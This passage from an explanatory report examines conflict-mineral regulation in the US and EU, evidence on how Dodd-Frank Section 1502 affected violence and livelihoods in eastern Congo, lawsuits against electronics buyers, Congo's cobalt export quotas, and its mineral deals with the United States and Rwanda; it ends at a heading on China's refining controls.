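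The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) covers different companies and a larger area. Since 2021 it has required importers of 3TG ores and metals above a yearly volume to follow the OECD steps for supplies from any conflict-affected or high-risk area. National authorities check the importers and order those that break the rules to correct the problem. Each member state decides what happens to importers that still refuse. Importers of finished goods have no duties under the regulation, so a company can bring servers into the EU without checking where their tantalum came from. *Responsible Minerals Information System* (2025), a European Commission leaflet, describes a platform where companies further down the supply chain can voluntarily share their sourcing practices.

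### How a court and the SEC's staff weakened Section 1502

The SEC's original rule required companies to describe some products as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'", referring to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and to post the description on their websites. Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that this requirement violated the First Amendment, whose free speech protections also limit what the government can make people say. The government can usually require companies to state plain facts about their products, but the judges thought this label made companies publicly accept moral blame for a war. They upheld most of the rest of the rule.

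The ruling removed the labeling requirement, the part of the rule that shoppers and investors could most easily have used. Within weeks the SEC's staff told companies that they did not have to use any of the labels and needed an outside audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free.

In April 2017, after the final judgment in the case, the SEC's staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that reported its inquiry into the country of origin but left out the due diligence that should follow. Since then, a company has been able to report that its tantalum may have come from Congo without describing any due diligence. The staff's statement doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the whole rule. But according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the statement was still in place for the filings due in June 2026, and the SEC had made no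 notable change to the rule.

In 2023, 1,017 companies filed conflict mineral disclosures, down from 1,321 in 2014. From a random sample of 100 of the 2023 filings, GAO estimated that 63 per cent of companies reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from. Of the companies that then did due diligence, it estimated that 62 per cent still couldn't determine the source. These inconclusive results have helped the law's opponents.

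Those opponents include SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda, who has cited Section 1502 as evidence that "social change through financial disclosure regulation does not usually work", in remarks that the law firm Ropes & Gray published. In Congress, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a repeal bill, *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), in January 2026. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 30 votes to 24, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-June, according to the log on wtfvote.us.

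In a June 2026 letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026), Huizenga and the chairman, French Hill, also asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the requirements. They cite a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. That is about $540,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. They also argue that the law has driven American firms out of central Africa and left the region to China, creating an "Africa-free" minerals market. That phrase comes from a Rwandan mining minister's testimony to Congress in 2015. Rwanda had its own reasons to dislike scrutiny of its exports, though the complaint about firms leaving has plenty of other support.

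The request to end the requirements seems to conflict with the law, which allows the president to end them once armed groups no longer take part in, and profit from, the trade in conflict minerals. M23 was still taxing coltan from Rubaya when Global Witness published its findings that same month. A waiver on national security grounds has no such condition, so it would be legally easier. Trump had previously considered suspending the law for two years, but he never signed the draft order, which leaked in February 2017.

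### Europe's audits and its narrower directive

The EU has kept its regulation but made it easier to comply with. In October 2025, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2071* (2025) recognised an industry audit scheme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, under the regulation for the first time. Importers can now use the scheme to help show that they meet the requirements, according to the Commission's *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2025). Eight months later, Global Witness reported that all eight smelters to which it had traced Rwandan coltan had passed this audit. The audit's main weakness is still that each assessor sees only one smelter's purchases, and recognition gives importers less reason to check for themselves. The Commission can withdraw recognition from a scheme that proves deficient. It is also reviewing the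 regulation, according to Z2's *How EU Regulations Are Changing 3TG Conflict Minerals Compliance* (2026).

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, could have covered the finished servers that its conflict minerals regulation misses. It obliges large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage across their supply chains, whatever the material. It would have applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to raise these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and to delay the duties until 2029. They also dropped the EU-wide rules under which victims could have sued. The directive would still cover the largest technology companies, because it also applies to foreign firms with enough European sales. But it would not cover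 many of the component makers and distributors that buy the metal and sit between those companies and the smelters.

### The boycott

Many buyers avoided Congolese minerals after Congress passed its conflict minerals law in 2010, although the law did not ban them. Congo then supplied around 15 per cent of the world's coltan and far less of its tin, tungsten and gold, so buyers could go elsewhere. Tracing every bag looked expensive, and mistakes could damage a brand.

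*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes the trade's rapid collapse. In September 2010 President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining in the eastern provinces of North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. Before he lifted the ban the following March, two electronics industry groups, whose members included Apple, Dell, HP and Microsoft, announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals did not fund conflict in Congo. Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying there. Satellite images show that forest clearing slowed around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but not around gold mines, which is consistent with the export figures. Chinese buyers, whom the law didn't cover, kept buying at a very large discount.

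Many people lost their income. Seay (2012), in *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?*, put the number of miners out of work at anywhere from tens of thousands to 2 million, a wide range probably because nobody had counted them. She reports that the Congolese nicknamed the measure "Obama's Law". A later study by the economist Jeffrey Bloem gives a firmer estimate, that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines surveyors visited fell by 42 to 51 per cent between 2009 and 2017.

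Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea compared infant deaths near the affected mines with infant deaths elsewhere, before and after the law. They estimated that deaths near the mines rose from about 60 to about 146 per 1,000 births, and found some evidence that mothers there were using less health care. Their university summarises the research in *Unintended consequences in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*. It is easier to believe that deaths rose than that they rose by this much, because the figures come from a national household survey. Few families in such surveys live beside a tin or coltan mine, so a small number of deaths can change the result a great deal.

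### Measuring the effect on violence

Most studies of violence after 2010 start from the same comparison. They count a territory in eastern Congo as exposed to the law if Kabila's ban covered it, or if a US State Department map from 2011 showed a mine there in a conflict zone. They then check whether violence changed more in exposed territories than in the others. In simplified form, the model in Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, is:

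violence in a territory in a given month = a × exposed + b × exposed × gold mines + c × exposed × other 3TG mines + controls

"Exposed" is 1 for an exposed territory after the law passed in July 2010, and 0 otherwise. The two mine terms are the number of gold mines and the number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in the territory, and b and c are the changes in violence associated with one more mine of each kind. The controls include mineral prices, rainfall, past violence, violence in neighboring areas, and fixed effects for each territory and each month.

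Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, made the first comparison of this kind, using 659 mines. Stoop and colleagues repeated it after surveyors had mapped 2,282 mines. *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem 2023) covers Congo and all its neighbors, since the law applies to them too. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) dated the law's effect from 2014, when companies first had to report. GAO did its own analysis for its 2024 review.

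| Study | Years covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | Looting of civilians more than doubled, and battles moved towards gold areas |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44 per cent, looting by 51 per cent and violence against civilians by 28 per cent |
| Bloem | Up to 2016 | The probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled, with no clear effect across all the covered countries together |
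| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | After 2014, conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines |
| GAO | 2004–2022 | In the average exposed territory with gold mines, the monthly chance of violence rose by 43 to 95 per cent, with no general change around the other mines |
| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | Violence spread across gold territories, with no measurable change around the other mines |

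Only Baik and colleagues found a general decline in conflict around any type of mine. Rockmore and colleagues object that the data in that study begin in 2010, so every year it treats as "before" falls after the law had passed and buyers had begun to leave. This is a fair criticism of the study as a measure of the law's overall effect, but the study may still show whether tin and coltan areas became calmer once the boycott eased and tagging spread. Rockmore and colleagues also point out that a new monitoring group, the Kivu Security Tracker, began reporting incidents that the main conflict database had missed. By 2018 it was the only source for 38 per cent of the violent events recorded in eastern Congo, up from 6 per cent a year earlier. Better reporting would make violence appear to rise, so it could inflate the result for gold but is unlikely to explain a decline.

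Other evidence suggests that conditions did improve at some tin and coltan mines. The UN's experts on Congo reported that armed groups had fewer opportunities to profit from these mines as tagging schemes expanded, and a 2017 State Department cable reported much the same. GAO itself found less violence in the exposed territories with the fewest tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and in those with the most, but not in those in between. This pattern is difficult to explain and could be chance.

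The six studies that agree about gold are weaker evidence than six independent findings would be, because most of them use the same conflict database and the same maps of mines. Rockmore and his colleagues work for the US federal government, and they thank the official whom GAO lists as the contact for its review. Their method and dates also match GAO's, so their paper adds detail to GAO's result more than it confirms it.

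A deeper weakness of the comparison is that Kabila's ban, the electronics companies' withdrawal and the American law all came within a year, in the same places, so no model can fully separate their effects. M23 also began its first rebellion in 2012 in North Kivu, part of the exposed area, over grievances about an earlier peace deal. Some of the violence that these studies attribute to the law may have come from that war. The SEC similarly objected that GAO's analysis inferred causes it couldn't establish. GAO responded by changing parts of its model and adding tests, including one that allowed for the rise in violence after 2017, but its findings barely changed. The studies could also understate the harm if fighters left exposed territories and attacked unexposed ones, because that would shrink the gap between the two.

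The evidence that the law failed to reduce violence is strong, since none of the studies finds an overall reduction. The evidence that it made gold areas more violent is fairly good, though the exact percentages are not very reliable. It is unclear whether the law helped at tin and coltan mines after 2014. All the data end by 2022, before M23 took Rubaya. Even if tagging did push armed groups out of some coltan mines, Rubaya, the largest of them, is now back under an armed group's control.

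### Why losing a mine's income can lead to looting

Parker and Vadheim explain the looting with Olson's idea of the stationary bandit, a group that protects the people it taxes only while the future tax income is worth more than what it could loot today.

Suppose an armed group collects $2,000 a month in taxes at a coltan mine, and could instead seize $10,000 worth of cattle, food and cash by robbing the nearby villages. If it expects to hold the mine for a year, taxing brings in $24,000, so it leaves the villages alone. If foreign buyers then withdraw and the tax falls to $500 a month, a year of taxing brings in only $6,000, and robbing the villages becomes more profitable. The group can still rob them because the boycott does not disarm it.

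Gold made this worse because it was easy to smuggle, and much of it went to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the American law didn't reach. Gold mines kept their value while coltan mines lost theirs, so armed groups moved to the gold mines and fought over them. Groups that already held gold mines might now lose them at any time, which also gave them a reason to rob people while they could. Bloem suggests that job losses also contributed, because miners who were out of work had less to lose by joining a militia.

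An ordinary fall in mineral prices leaves an armed group with a smaller income from the same mine. The boycott instead took away most of the income from some mines within months and left it intact at others a day's walk away. This difference may explain why the boycott did not reduce violence, even though Berman and colleagues found that higher mineral prices bring more of it.

Supporters of the law hoped that armed groups would eventually run short of money, lose men and weapons, and allow the state to take their place. Stoop and colleagues tested this by following events for five years after the law passed, and found that violence was still higher than before. Some groups had turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil. Where the state did take over mines, control often passed to politicians and army officers loyal to Kabila, who could tax the diggers just as the rebels had.

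### Lawsuits against buyers

Because the disclosure rules carry no penalty for buying from an armed group, campaigners have tried suing companies. In 2019 the legal group International Rights Advocates sued Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla on behalf of Congolese children killed or injured in cobalt mines, and their families. The suit relied on an American law that lets victims of forced labour sue anyone who knowingly profits from taking part in a venture that uses it. In March 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that buying cobalt through a global supply chain doesn't amount to taking part in a venture with the people who run the mines.

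That reasoning would protect almost any company that buys through intermediaries, including any buyer of capacitors or servers. It also gives buyers a reason not to help improve conditions at a mine, because the more involved they get, the more they may look like participants.

In December 2024, Congo's government filed criminal complaints against Apple France, Apple Retail France and Apple Retail Belgium, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hit With Criminal Complaints Over Congo Mineral Trade* (2024). It accused them of handling stolen goods and of using minerals pillaged by armed groups and laundered through international supply chains. Belgium appointed an investigating magistrate within weeks, according to Reuters' *Investigating magistrate appointed in Belgium in Congo conflict minerals case* (2025). French prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, but the Belgian investigation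 was still open in November 2025, according to Reuters' *US group sues Apple over Congo conflict minerals* (2025).

To prove a charge of handling stolen goods, prosecutors must show that particular metal came from particular thieves, and smelting destroys that link. This protects smugglers from customs officers, and it also protects Apple in court, whether or not Apple wants it to. Prosecutors would probably need a smelter's purchase records, and most of the relevant smelters are in China.

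International Rights Advocates tried a third approach in November 2025, when it sued Apple again in a local court in Washington. The group alleges that Apple's supply chain still includes cobalt, tin, tantalum and tungsten linked to forced labour and armed groups, according to Daily Sabah's *Apple sued over use of conflict-linked minerals from Congo, Rwanda*. Apple denied wrongdoing over Congo's earlier complaints. The new case is based on consumer protection law and concerns whether Apple misled its customers about its sourcing. This should be easier to prove than a link to a single mine, because the group only has to show that Apple's public assurances went further than its knowledge. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less about its sourcing.

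In November 2026, residents of Kolwezi sued the Chinese-owned copper and cobalt mine COMMUS in Congo over toxic pollution, according to RAID's *DRC residents spearhead lawsuit against Chinese mining giant over toxic pollution* (2026). The 27 plaintiffs also accuse the government of failing to protect them, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *The human cost of the electric vehicle boom*. The case does not involve armed groups. Because the mine is next to their homes, the plaintiffs don't need to trace metal through a smelter, which was the problem that defeated the cobalt case. Winning damages from a large investor in a Congolese court will still be difficult.

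### Leaving or staying

The laws and lawsuits have changed what companies do, mostly by making them keep records. Industry representatives told GAO that the American rule had encouraged companies to track who handles their minerals and had raised awareness of the risk of funding armed groups. Smelter audits and tagging developed in response to these demands. Some buyers have stopped sourcing from the region, as Apple did when it told its suppliers to avoid 3TG from Congo and Rwanda.

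Apple had a good reason, because if tags can't separate Rubaya coltan from Rwandan coltan, a buyer who wants to avoid Rubaya coltan has to refuse both. Continuing to buy while monitoring the supply chain works only if the monitoring is reliable. A company that keeps buying based on a bad audit funds M23 and gives its customers false assurance.

One company's withdrawal does little to M23 if others buy the ore, and China's imports from Rwanda have grown as American imports have stopped. A partial boycott may also hurt miners and traders before it hurts M23, because M23's levy is fixed at $4 a kilogram. If the remaining buyers demanded a 20% discount on a price of $44 a kilogram, miners and traders would lose $8.80 a kilogram, and M23 would lose nothing until miners stopped digging or it had to cut its levy. Miners and traders probably bore the discount first when Chinese buyers stayed on after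 2010.

A complete boycott would cut off the levy, but it would also repeat the 2010 experiment on a larger population. M23 might not turn to looting as the small militias of that time did, because it governs cities, has thousands of Rwandan troops beside it and could tax residents in other ways. The people of Rubaya would lose their income whether or not M23 turned to looting.

The OECD guidance offers a better rule than choosing between two whole countries. Under it, buyers should immediately stop buying from suppliers linked to an armed group, which plainly covers Rubaya and any exporter that traders say buys from there. They need not drop the Bisie tin mine, whose ore they can trace to the smelter, though Apple's order excludes Bisie's tin along with Rubaya's coltan. For Rwandan coltan, the fairest course is to suspend purchases from exporters who won't let a laboratory test the ore before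 smelting and keep buying from those who will. This would reward honest Rwandan mines, but it depends on reference samples that Rwanda's government has so far been slow to provide.

Server makers and cloud companies can't buy ore, so they can't apply this rule themselves, but they can press capacitor makers to refuse powder from smelters that accept untested Rwandan coltan. A smelter that lost those customers would lose some of its best business. It could still sell tantalum to makers of alloys and cutting tools, and M23 would keep collecting its $4 on that part of the trade.

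## Congo's export quotas and minerals-for-security deals

Conflict mineral laws are meant to change conditions at the mine through the companies that buy the metal. Congo's government has instead tried to use its position as the seller. In the southern copper belt it controls the roads and border posts, so it can stop cobalt from leaving, and since February 2025 it has done so twice to push up the price. In the Kivus, M23 rebels hold Rubaya and the border crossing at Goma, and the government has offered minerals to the United States in the hope of help against them.

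### Two cobalt bans and a quota

Cobalt cost only around $22,000 a tonne in early 2025 because Congolese output had grown faster than demand. That February the government stopped all cobalt exports. Eight months later its regulator for strategic minerals, ARECOMS, replaced the ban with quotas. The cap is 96,600 tonnes, about half of what Congo exported in 2024, according to Ncube's *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (2026). ARECOMS shared most of this out in proportion to past exports. The largest quotas belong to CMOC of China, the Swiss-based Glencore and Eurasian Resources Group, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

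The price of cobalt hydroxide, the crude product that makes up most of Congo's exports, quickly more than quadrupled, then fell by almost half after peaking in April 2026. allAfrica's *La RDC suspend ses exportations de cobalt* (2026) reports that cobalt fell 42 per cent, from about $58,000 a tonne in early 2026, when exports resumed under the quotas, to about $33,500 in late November.

ARECOMS then announced a second ban, from 30 November until further notice. It blamed slowing consumption, rising stocks and speculation for a decline that began in June. The ban covers every producer, from industrial mines to artisanal diggers, according to *Government suspends exports of cobalt* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. ARECOMS will review it after four months.

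Congo shipped 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, against more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. To earn as much from the smaller amount, it needed a price that was higher by a factor of at least

145,000 ÷ 61,441 ≈ 2.4

At its April peak, cobalt hydroxide cost more than four times its early-2025 low, so the policy was paying well. By November it cost only a little over twice the low, and Congo was probably earning slightly less than if it had kept exporting at the 2024 rate and the early-2025 price. That comparison understates the policy's benefit because it leaves out the cobalt Congo held back and can still sell, and the possibility that unrestricted exports would have pushed the price lower still. A diplomat in Kinshasa told Radio France Internationale, which wrote the allAfrica article, that the first ban had worked rather well.

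### Why a dominant seller can raise the price

A country with a small share of a market gains nothing by holding back, because buyers go elsewhere. Congo mined about three-quarters of the world's cobalt before the first ban, so buyers had few other places to go. Economists describe this with elasticities, which measure how much people buy or produce in response to a 1 per cent rise in price. Let s be Congo's share of world supply, d the percentage by which total demand falls, and r the percentage by which other producers raise their output. Each 1 per cent rise in the price then costs Congo

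e = (d + (1 − s) × r) ÷ s

per cent of its sales. If e is below 1, Congo gains more from the higher price than it loses in volume.

If, for illustration, the price elasticity of demand (d) is 0.3 within a year and that of other countries' supply (r) is 0.5, then with Congo's market share of 0.75, the elasticity of demand for its exports (e) is 0.57, and restricting exports raises its income. For a country with a tenth of the market, e would be 7.5. Over several years, though, battery makers can redesign their cells and other countries can open mines. If d rises to 0.7 and r to 1.5, Congo's e reaches 1.4, and the same restriction lowers its income.

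The same policy would suit coltan poorly. Congo mined 42 per cent of the world's tantalum in 2024, which gives an e of about 1.4 even with the one-year values. This estimate assumes the government could close every mine, but it cannot close Rubaya.

### What weakens the restriction

Unsold cobalt is the most immediate problem. Congolese mines dig copper and cobalt from the same ore, and a high copper price gives them reason to keep working when they can't sell the cobalt. If they had kept producing cobalt at their 2024 export rate, they would have accumulated about 84,000 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, more than they shipped. The real stockpile is probably smaller, because plants can put less effort into recovering cobalt, and Ncube reports that the quotas are pushing miners towards copper. But buyers know that Congo has unsold cobalt and that ARECOMS may release it.

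The price fell even though Congo's official exports to the end of September were 15 per cent below the cap for that period (72,450 tonnes, or three-quarters of the annual 96,600). Weak demand and existing stocks are a better explanation than companies breaking their quotas.

Indonesia, the second-largest cobalt producer, gets the metal as a by-product of nickel, so its plants keep producing it whatever Congo does, and a Congolese export ban raises their income. Their costs have also risen, because they leach the ore with sulphuric acid. The IEA reports that conflict in the Middle East, which produces a quarter of the world's sulphur, has made the acid more expensive. Recycled batteries also supply cobalt, and car makers can avoid the metal by choosing lithium iron phosphate cells. An export ban imposed at a week's notice gives them another reason to do so. Investment by companies that focus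 on battery materials fell 20 per cent in 2025, which the IEA attributes to changing battery chemistry, oversupply and uncertain policy.

A quota also pushes the price of cobalt in Kolwezi below the price abroad, because traders can't export everything they buy. Anyone who gets a truckload over the border without a permit earns the difference. Cobalt hydroxide is much harder to smuggle than gold, since it leaves a limited number of plants in heavy bags on roads that the state controls. But the controls still depend on customs officers, who can take bribes.

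The legal permits are valuable as well. If stranded cobalt sells for $20,000 a tonne inside Congo and $33,500 abroad, the right to export 1,000 tonnes is worth $13.5 million to whoever gets it. In June 2026 ARECOMS announced that companies would forfeit any first-half quota they had not used by the end of the month, and that it would move those rights into its own "strategic quota", according to Mining Weekly's *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). This is reasonable in that an unused permit earns the treasury nothing. But it gives officials a pool of permits to hand out, and a company could miss the deadline because an official delayed its paperwork. None of this proves that anyone has paid for a permit. The deadline may also have lowered the cobalt price by encouraging companies to ship before they lost their quotas. ARECOMS now plans to revise the way it allocates quotas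 while the ban lasts.

The government has also tried to keep more processing in the country. In August 2026 it banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, the ground and enriched ore that still needs smelting or refining. Diarra (2026) reports in *DR Congo Bans Copper and Cobalt Concentrate Exports, Lifting the Copper Price* that the order sent copper to its highest price since January. This matters more to server makers than the cobalt bans, because a server contains far more copper than cobalt.

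### What Congo promised the United States

In February 2025, with M23 in Goma and Bukavu, President Félix Tshisekedi wrote to Donald Trump offering access to Congo's minerals in return for security assistance, according to an article on the left-wing site ZNetwork. The offer led to the *Strategic Partnership Agreement*, which the U.S. and DRC governments signed in Washington on 4 December 2025.

Congo must draw up a list of mineral deposits and unexplored areas, called the Strategic Asset Reserve. Opening one of these to investors takes several steps:

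1. Congo notifies a joint committee of five American and five Congolese officials, which decides by consensus.
2. American companies have three months to make an offer. Those that do get three months to negotiate, renewable once.
3. If Congo has accepted no American offer after nine months, it invites bids from "aligned" companies, a category that some Congolese firms can qualify for.
4. If there is still no deal after twelve months, the matter goes back to the committee.

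Bidders have to show how their project would supply the American market. Congo makes the final choice, but it can't quickly sell a listed deposit to a Chinese company that offers more. The rest of the agreement is similarly uneven:

| Subject | Congo | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral sales | Must offer minerals from the listed projects first to American and aligned buyers | May give technical help |
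| Tax | Must offer investors stable tax terms for ten years, renewable, and change its laws within twelve months | May consider investing |
| Cobalt | Must notify the United States of changes to quotas or bans | Can discuss them but has no veto |
| Railway to Lobito, Angola | Aims to send 50 per cent of state-marketed copper and 30 per cent of state-marketed cobalt this way within five years | Intends to help raise finance |
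| Security | Will explore a memorandum | Will explore a memorandum |

The IEA's summary, *DRC-US Strategic Partnership Agreement*, presents the railway figures as targets for mineral exports in general. In the treaty, the figures cover only what the Congolese state and its companies choose to sell from their own shares of production, which is much less.

The agreement does not require either government to spend money, and the United States does not promise to defend Congo. Either side can withdraw, but withdrawal takes effect only after five years, so Congo's next president would inherit the terms. Congo kept the right to sign similar partnerships with other countries. The joint committee first met in February 2026, when Congo submitted its first list of assets, according to a joint statement on allAfrica.

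### What Congo and Rwanda agreed about minerals

The *Peace Agreement* that Congo and Rwanda signed in Washington on 27 June 2025 requires both countries to respect each other's territory and stop supporting armed groups. Congo has to neutralise the FDLR, a militia with roots among the perpetrators of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, and Rwanda has to disengage its forces. M23 did not sign, and Congo has been negotiating with it separately in Doha, with Qatar as mediator. Presidents Tshisekedi and Paul Kagame endorsed the agreement in Washington on the day Congo signed its partnership with the United States.

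In the *Regional Economic Integration Framework*, the DRC and Rwandan governments commit to prosecuting and excluding anyone in the mineral trade, from small traders to smelters, who has helped to finance armed groups. They also plan to publish data on mine inspections, production and exports, and to align their mining taxes so that smugglers gain less by crossing the border. Each country would have tolling centres where unpaid tax on a shipment would go automatically to the country owed it, and independent verifiers would monitor the process.

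Publishing production data would help most if the data covered individual mines, because smelter audits lack those totals.

The tolling centres would do less about M23, because it collects its $4 a kilogram long before the ore reaches the border. A centre at Goma could send Kinshasa its tax on a 50-kilogram bag, but M23 would already have collected $200. The tax might even give Kinshasa a financial interest in the trade continuing.

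Both governments describe the implementation steps as "instructive and not prescriptive", so neither breaks its word by skipping one.

### Offering a mine that M23 holds

Congo's offer to the United States reportedly included Rubaya, a tantalum deposit under M23's control. The Ugandan newspaper *Monitor* reported on a document containing the offer, and Global Witness cites that report in *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (allAfrica, 2026).

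The government gave up little by offering Rubaya, since it was earning nothing from the mines. No American company could work there while M23 held the town, so the offer would be worth something only if Washington helped to get M23 out, which is presumably what the government intended.

However, the United States can get tantalum from the region even if Congo does not recover Rubaya. S&P Global (2025) reports that the United States signed a separate framework with Rwanda on mining and mineral processing at the same time. A plant in Rwanda could supply American buyers whoever held Rubaya, and unless Rwanda's controls on origin improve, some of the ore would probably come from Rubaya anyway. The offer therefore does not give Washington a very strong reason to want M23 gone.

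### Sanctions

Financial sanctions are the main pressure Washington has applied. They freeze a target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks usually refuse to deal with it too, because they need access to the dollar system. This affects the coltan trade because traders sell coltan for dollars.

In August 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned two Hong Kong traders, East Rise and Star Dragon, along with a Congolese mining cooperative and PARECO-FF, a militia that had controlled mines at Rubaya before M23 took over. The sanctions punished a trade that M23 had already seized. They went further than American disclosure law, which has no penalty for buying conflict minerals, but small trading companies are easy to replace, as Sunrise's suspension in Rwanda showed.

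The United States has now imposed five rounds of sanctions, including on the Rwandan army, according to allAfrica's *Un an après sa ratification, où en est l'accord de paix* (2026). Unlike a company, an army can't evade sanctions by reopening under another name. By early March 2026, the United States had also sanctioned Rwandan commanders. In April it sanctioned Joseph Kabila, Congo's former president, whom it accuses of ties to M23.

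### One year after the ceremony

Rwandan troops were supposed to leave Congo by mid-July 2026, four months after the sanctions on Rwandan commanders. They missed the deadline, and Rwanda still denies having soldiers there. An independent monitoring group, the Baromètre des accords de paix en Afrique, estimated that the parties had carried out 33.3 per cent of the accord by the end of October, down from 35 per cent in July, according to allAfrica's *Bilan mitigé des accords de Washington, un an après leur signature* (2026). The parties have yet to approve the operational plan for neutralising the FDLR and withdrawing the Rwandan troops. Each side makes its own step conditional on the other's, and the last publicly confirmed meeting of their monthly security talks was in September.

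M23 captured Uvira, a city in South Kivu, within days of the December ceremony and left it in January. In August, M23 and Congo agreed on a timetable for talks and a way of monitoring ceasefire violations, according to allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree on Peace Roadmap* (2026). The two still disagree about sanctions, detainees and political reform, and the fighting has continued.

Amnesty International interviewed 26 people about events between January 2025 and March 2026 at two mines under M23 control, Rubaya and the Lomera gold mine in South Kivu. It documented the deaths of 18 artisanal miners, according to *Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo* (Boechat, 2026). Fighters or guards allegedly beat ten of them to death and shot two, and the other six were found dead after being abducted. Many of the interviews cover months after the June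 2025 agreement, which evidently did not stop the abuses.

The commercial side of the deals has moved faster than the security side. The trader Mercuria has delivered 12,000 tonnes of Congolese copper to the American reserve, roughly the amount in 8.7 million A100 cards. The tungsten producer Almonty says it has contracts to buy more than 100 tonnes of ore a month in Rwanda. Congo's copper comes from the south, where M23 has no presence, so copper shipments can continue even without peace in the east.

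### The arguments for and against

The DRC Embassy in Washington presents the agreements as a way to secure peace, sovereignty and development after three decades of instability. Trump's envoy, Massad Boulos, praises a "path to peace", according to *L'optimisme de façade de l'administration Trump face à l'enlisement sur le terrain* (2026), an article on the Congolese site mediacongo.net. Supporters can point to M23's departure from Uvira and to the Bisie tin mine, which reopened in 2025 after Washington asked M23 to withdraw from the area. American ownership of a mine also gives Washington a reason to keep up the pressure.

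Investment has been harder to find. Agenzia Fides' *Copper and cobalt from Congo soon in American hands* (2026) describes the largest deal so far, which is still preliminary, as a first concrete step. The US-backed Orion consortium would buy a 40 per cent stake in two of Glencore's copper and cobalt mines and could direct sales to buyers it chose, while Glencore would continue to run the mines. ZNetwork values the transaction at $9 billion. Most of the money would go to Glencore for mines that already exist, and their cobalt would still need export permits from ARECOMS.

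Public Citizen's *Critical Minerals and Contested Sovereignty* (2026), a memo that the American campaign group wrote with three other organisations, argues that the partnership gives Washington a say in Congo's most valuable assets without a vote in the Congolese parliament. Congolese lawyers have challenged the partnership in the constitutional court. The memo also says that Americans must hold a majority stake in the projects, but a project can qualify with 40 per cent American or aligned ownership plus effective control. The treaty's wording does support the memo's claim that Congo's duties are firmer than America's.

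Neema (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, raises a different concern, that the partnership could harm American interests. In May 2026 Tshisekedi said that Washington required a change to Congo's constitution, which his coalition wants to amend so that he can run for a third term. The agreement does commit Congo to any "legislative and constitutional reforms" needed to align its laws. Neema argues that these provisions require changes only to tax and mining law, and notes that Washington has not contradicted the president. He warns that a contested third term could bring unrest to the copper and cobalt region, which the eastern war has not reached so far. American companies would then be less willing to invest there, and firms more willing to take risks could replace them.

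### Effects on the resource curse

Dutch disease, one part of the resource curse, is a minor concern with these deals because they have brought in little new money so far. Large mining investments could later raise the value of the currency and make other exports less competitive, though processing ore in Congo would create some industry besides mining.

Rent-seeking is a bigger worry. Cobalt quotas create permits worth millions of dollars, and officials who choose which deposits to list and which bids to accept will attract people who want favours. In Mehlum and colleagues' terms, Congo's institutions are grabber-friendly, and these policies increase the rents available to capture. The partnership includes a useful remedy, a review of who really owns and runs Congo's state mining companies. However, the two governments must keep the information they exchange under the partnership confidential,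 so Congolese citizens may never see the results.

The partnership may also make the government less dependent on its citizens. A rentier state can neglect taxpayers because mining revenue funds it, and foreign backing can have a similar effect on a president who needs protection more than votes. The ten-year tax terms would make it harder for a later government to take a larger share of mining profits, though they might also attract investment in mines that would otherwise not be built.

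Artisanal miners could lose from the cobalt bans even when the world price rises. While exports are banned, depots have less reason to buy, so diggers may earn less even as permit holders earn more. Berman and colleagues' results on prices and violence can't predict what will happen in Kolwezi, because they depend on a higher world price making the local mine more valuable, and an export ban breaks that link. The unrest that followed the suspension of artisanal mining there in December 2025 is a closer precedent.

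The accord with Rwanda could do the most good by cutting off armed groups' income from mines. Excluding traders and smelters who finance these groups, and publishing each mine's output, would make Rubaya coltan much harder to sell. Both measures depend heavily on Rwanda, which earns $3 on every kilogram of smuggled coltan for which its levy is paid.

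## China's refining controls and the dispute over chips

China's power over the supply of minor metals in AI hardware comes from refining, whereas Congo can push up the price of cobalt because it mines about three-quarters of the world's supply. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's gallium and rare earths, according to the IEA, including ore mined in other countries such as Myanmar. Since 2023 its Ministry of Commerce has used export licences and bans on these metals to retaliate against American restrictions on chips, and later against American tariffs.

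### Why refineries are harder to replace than mines

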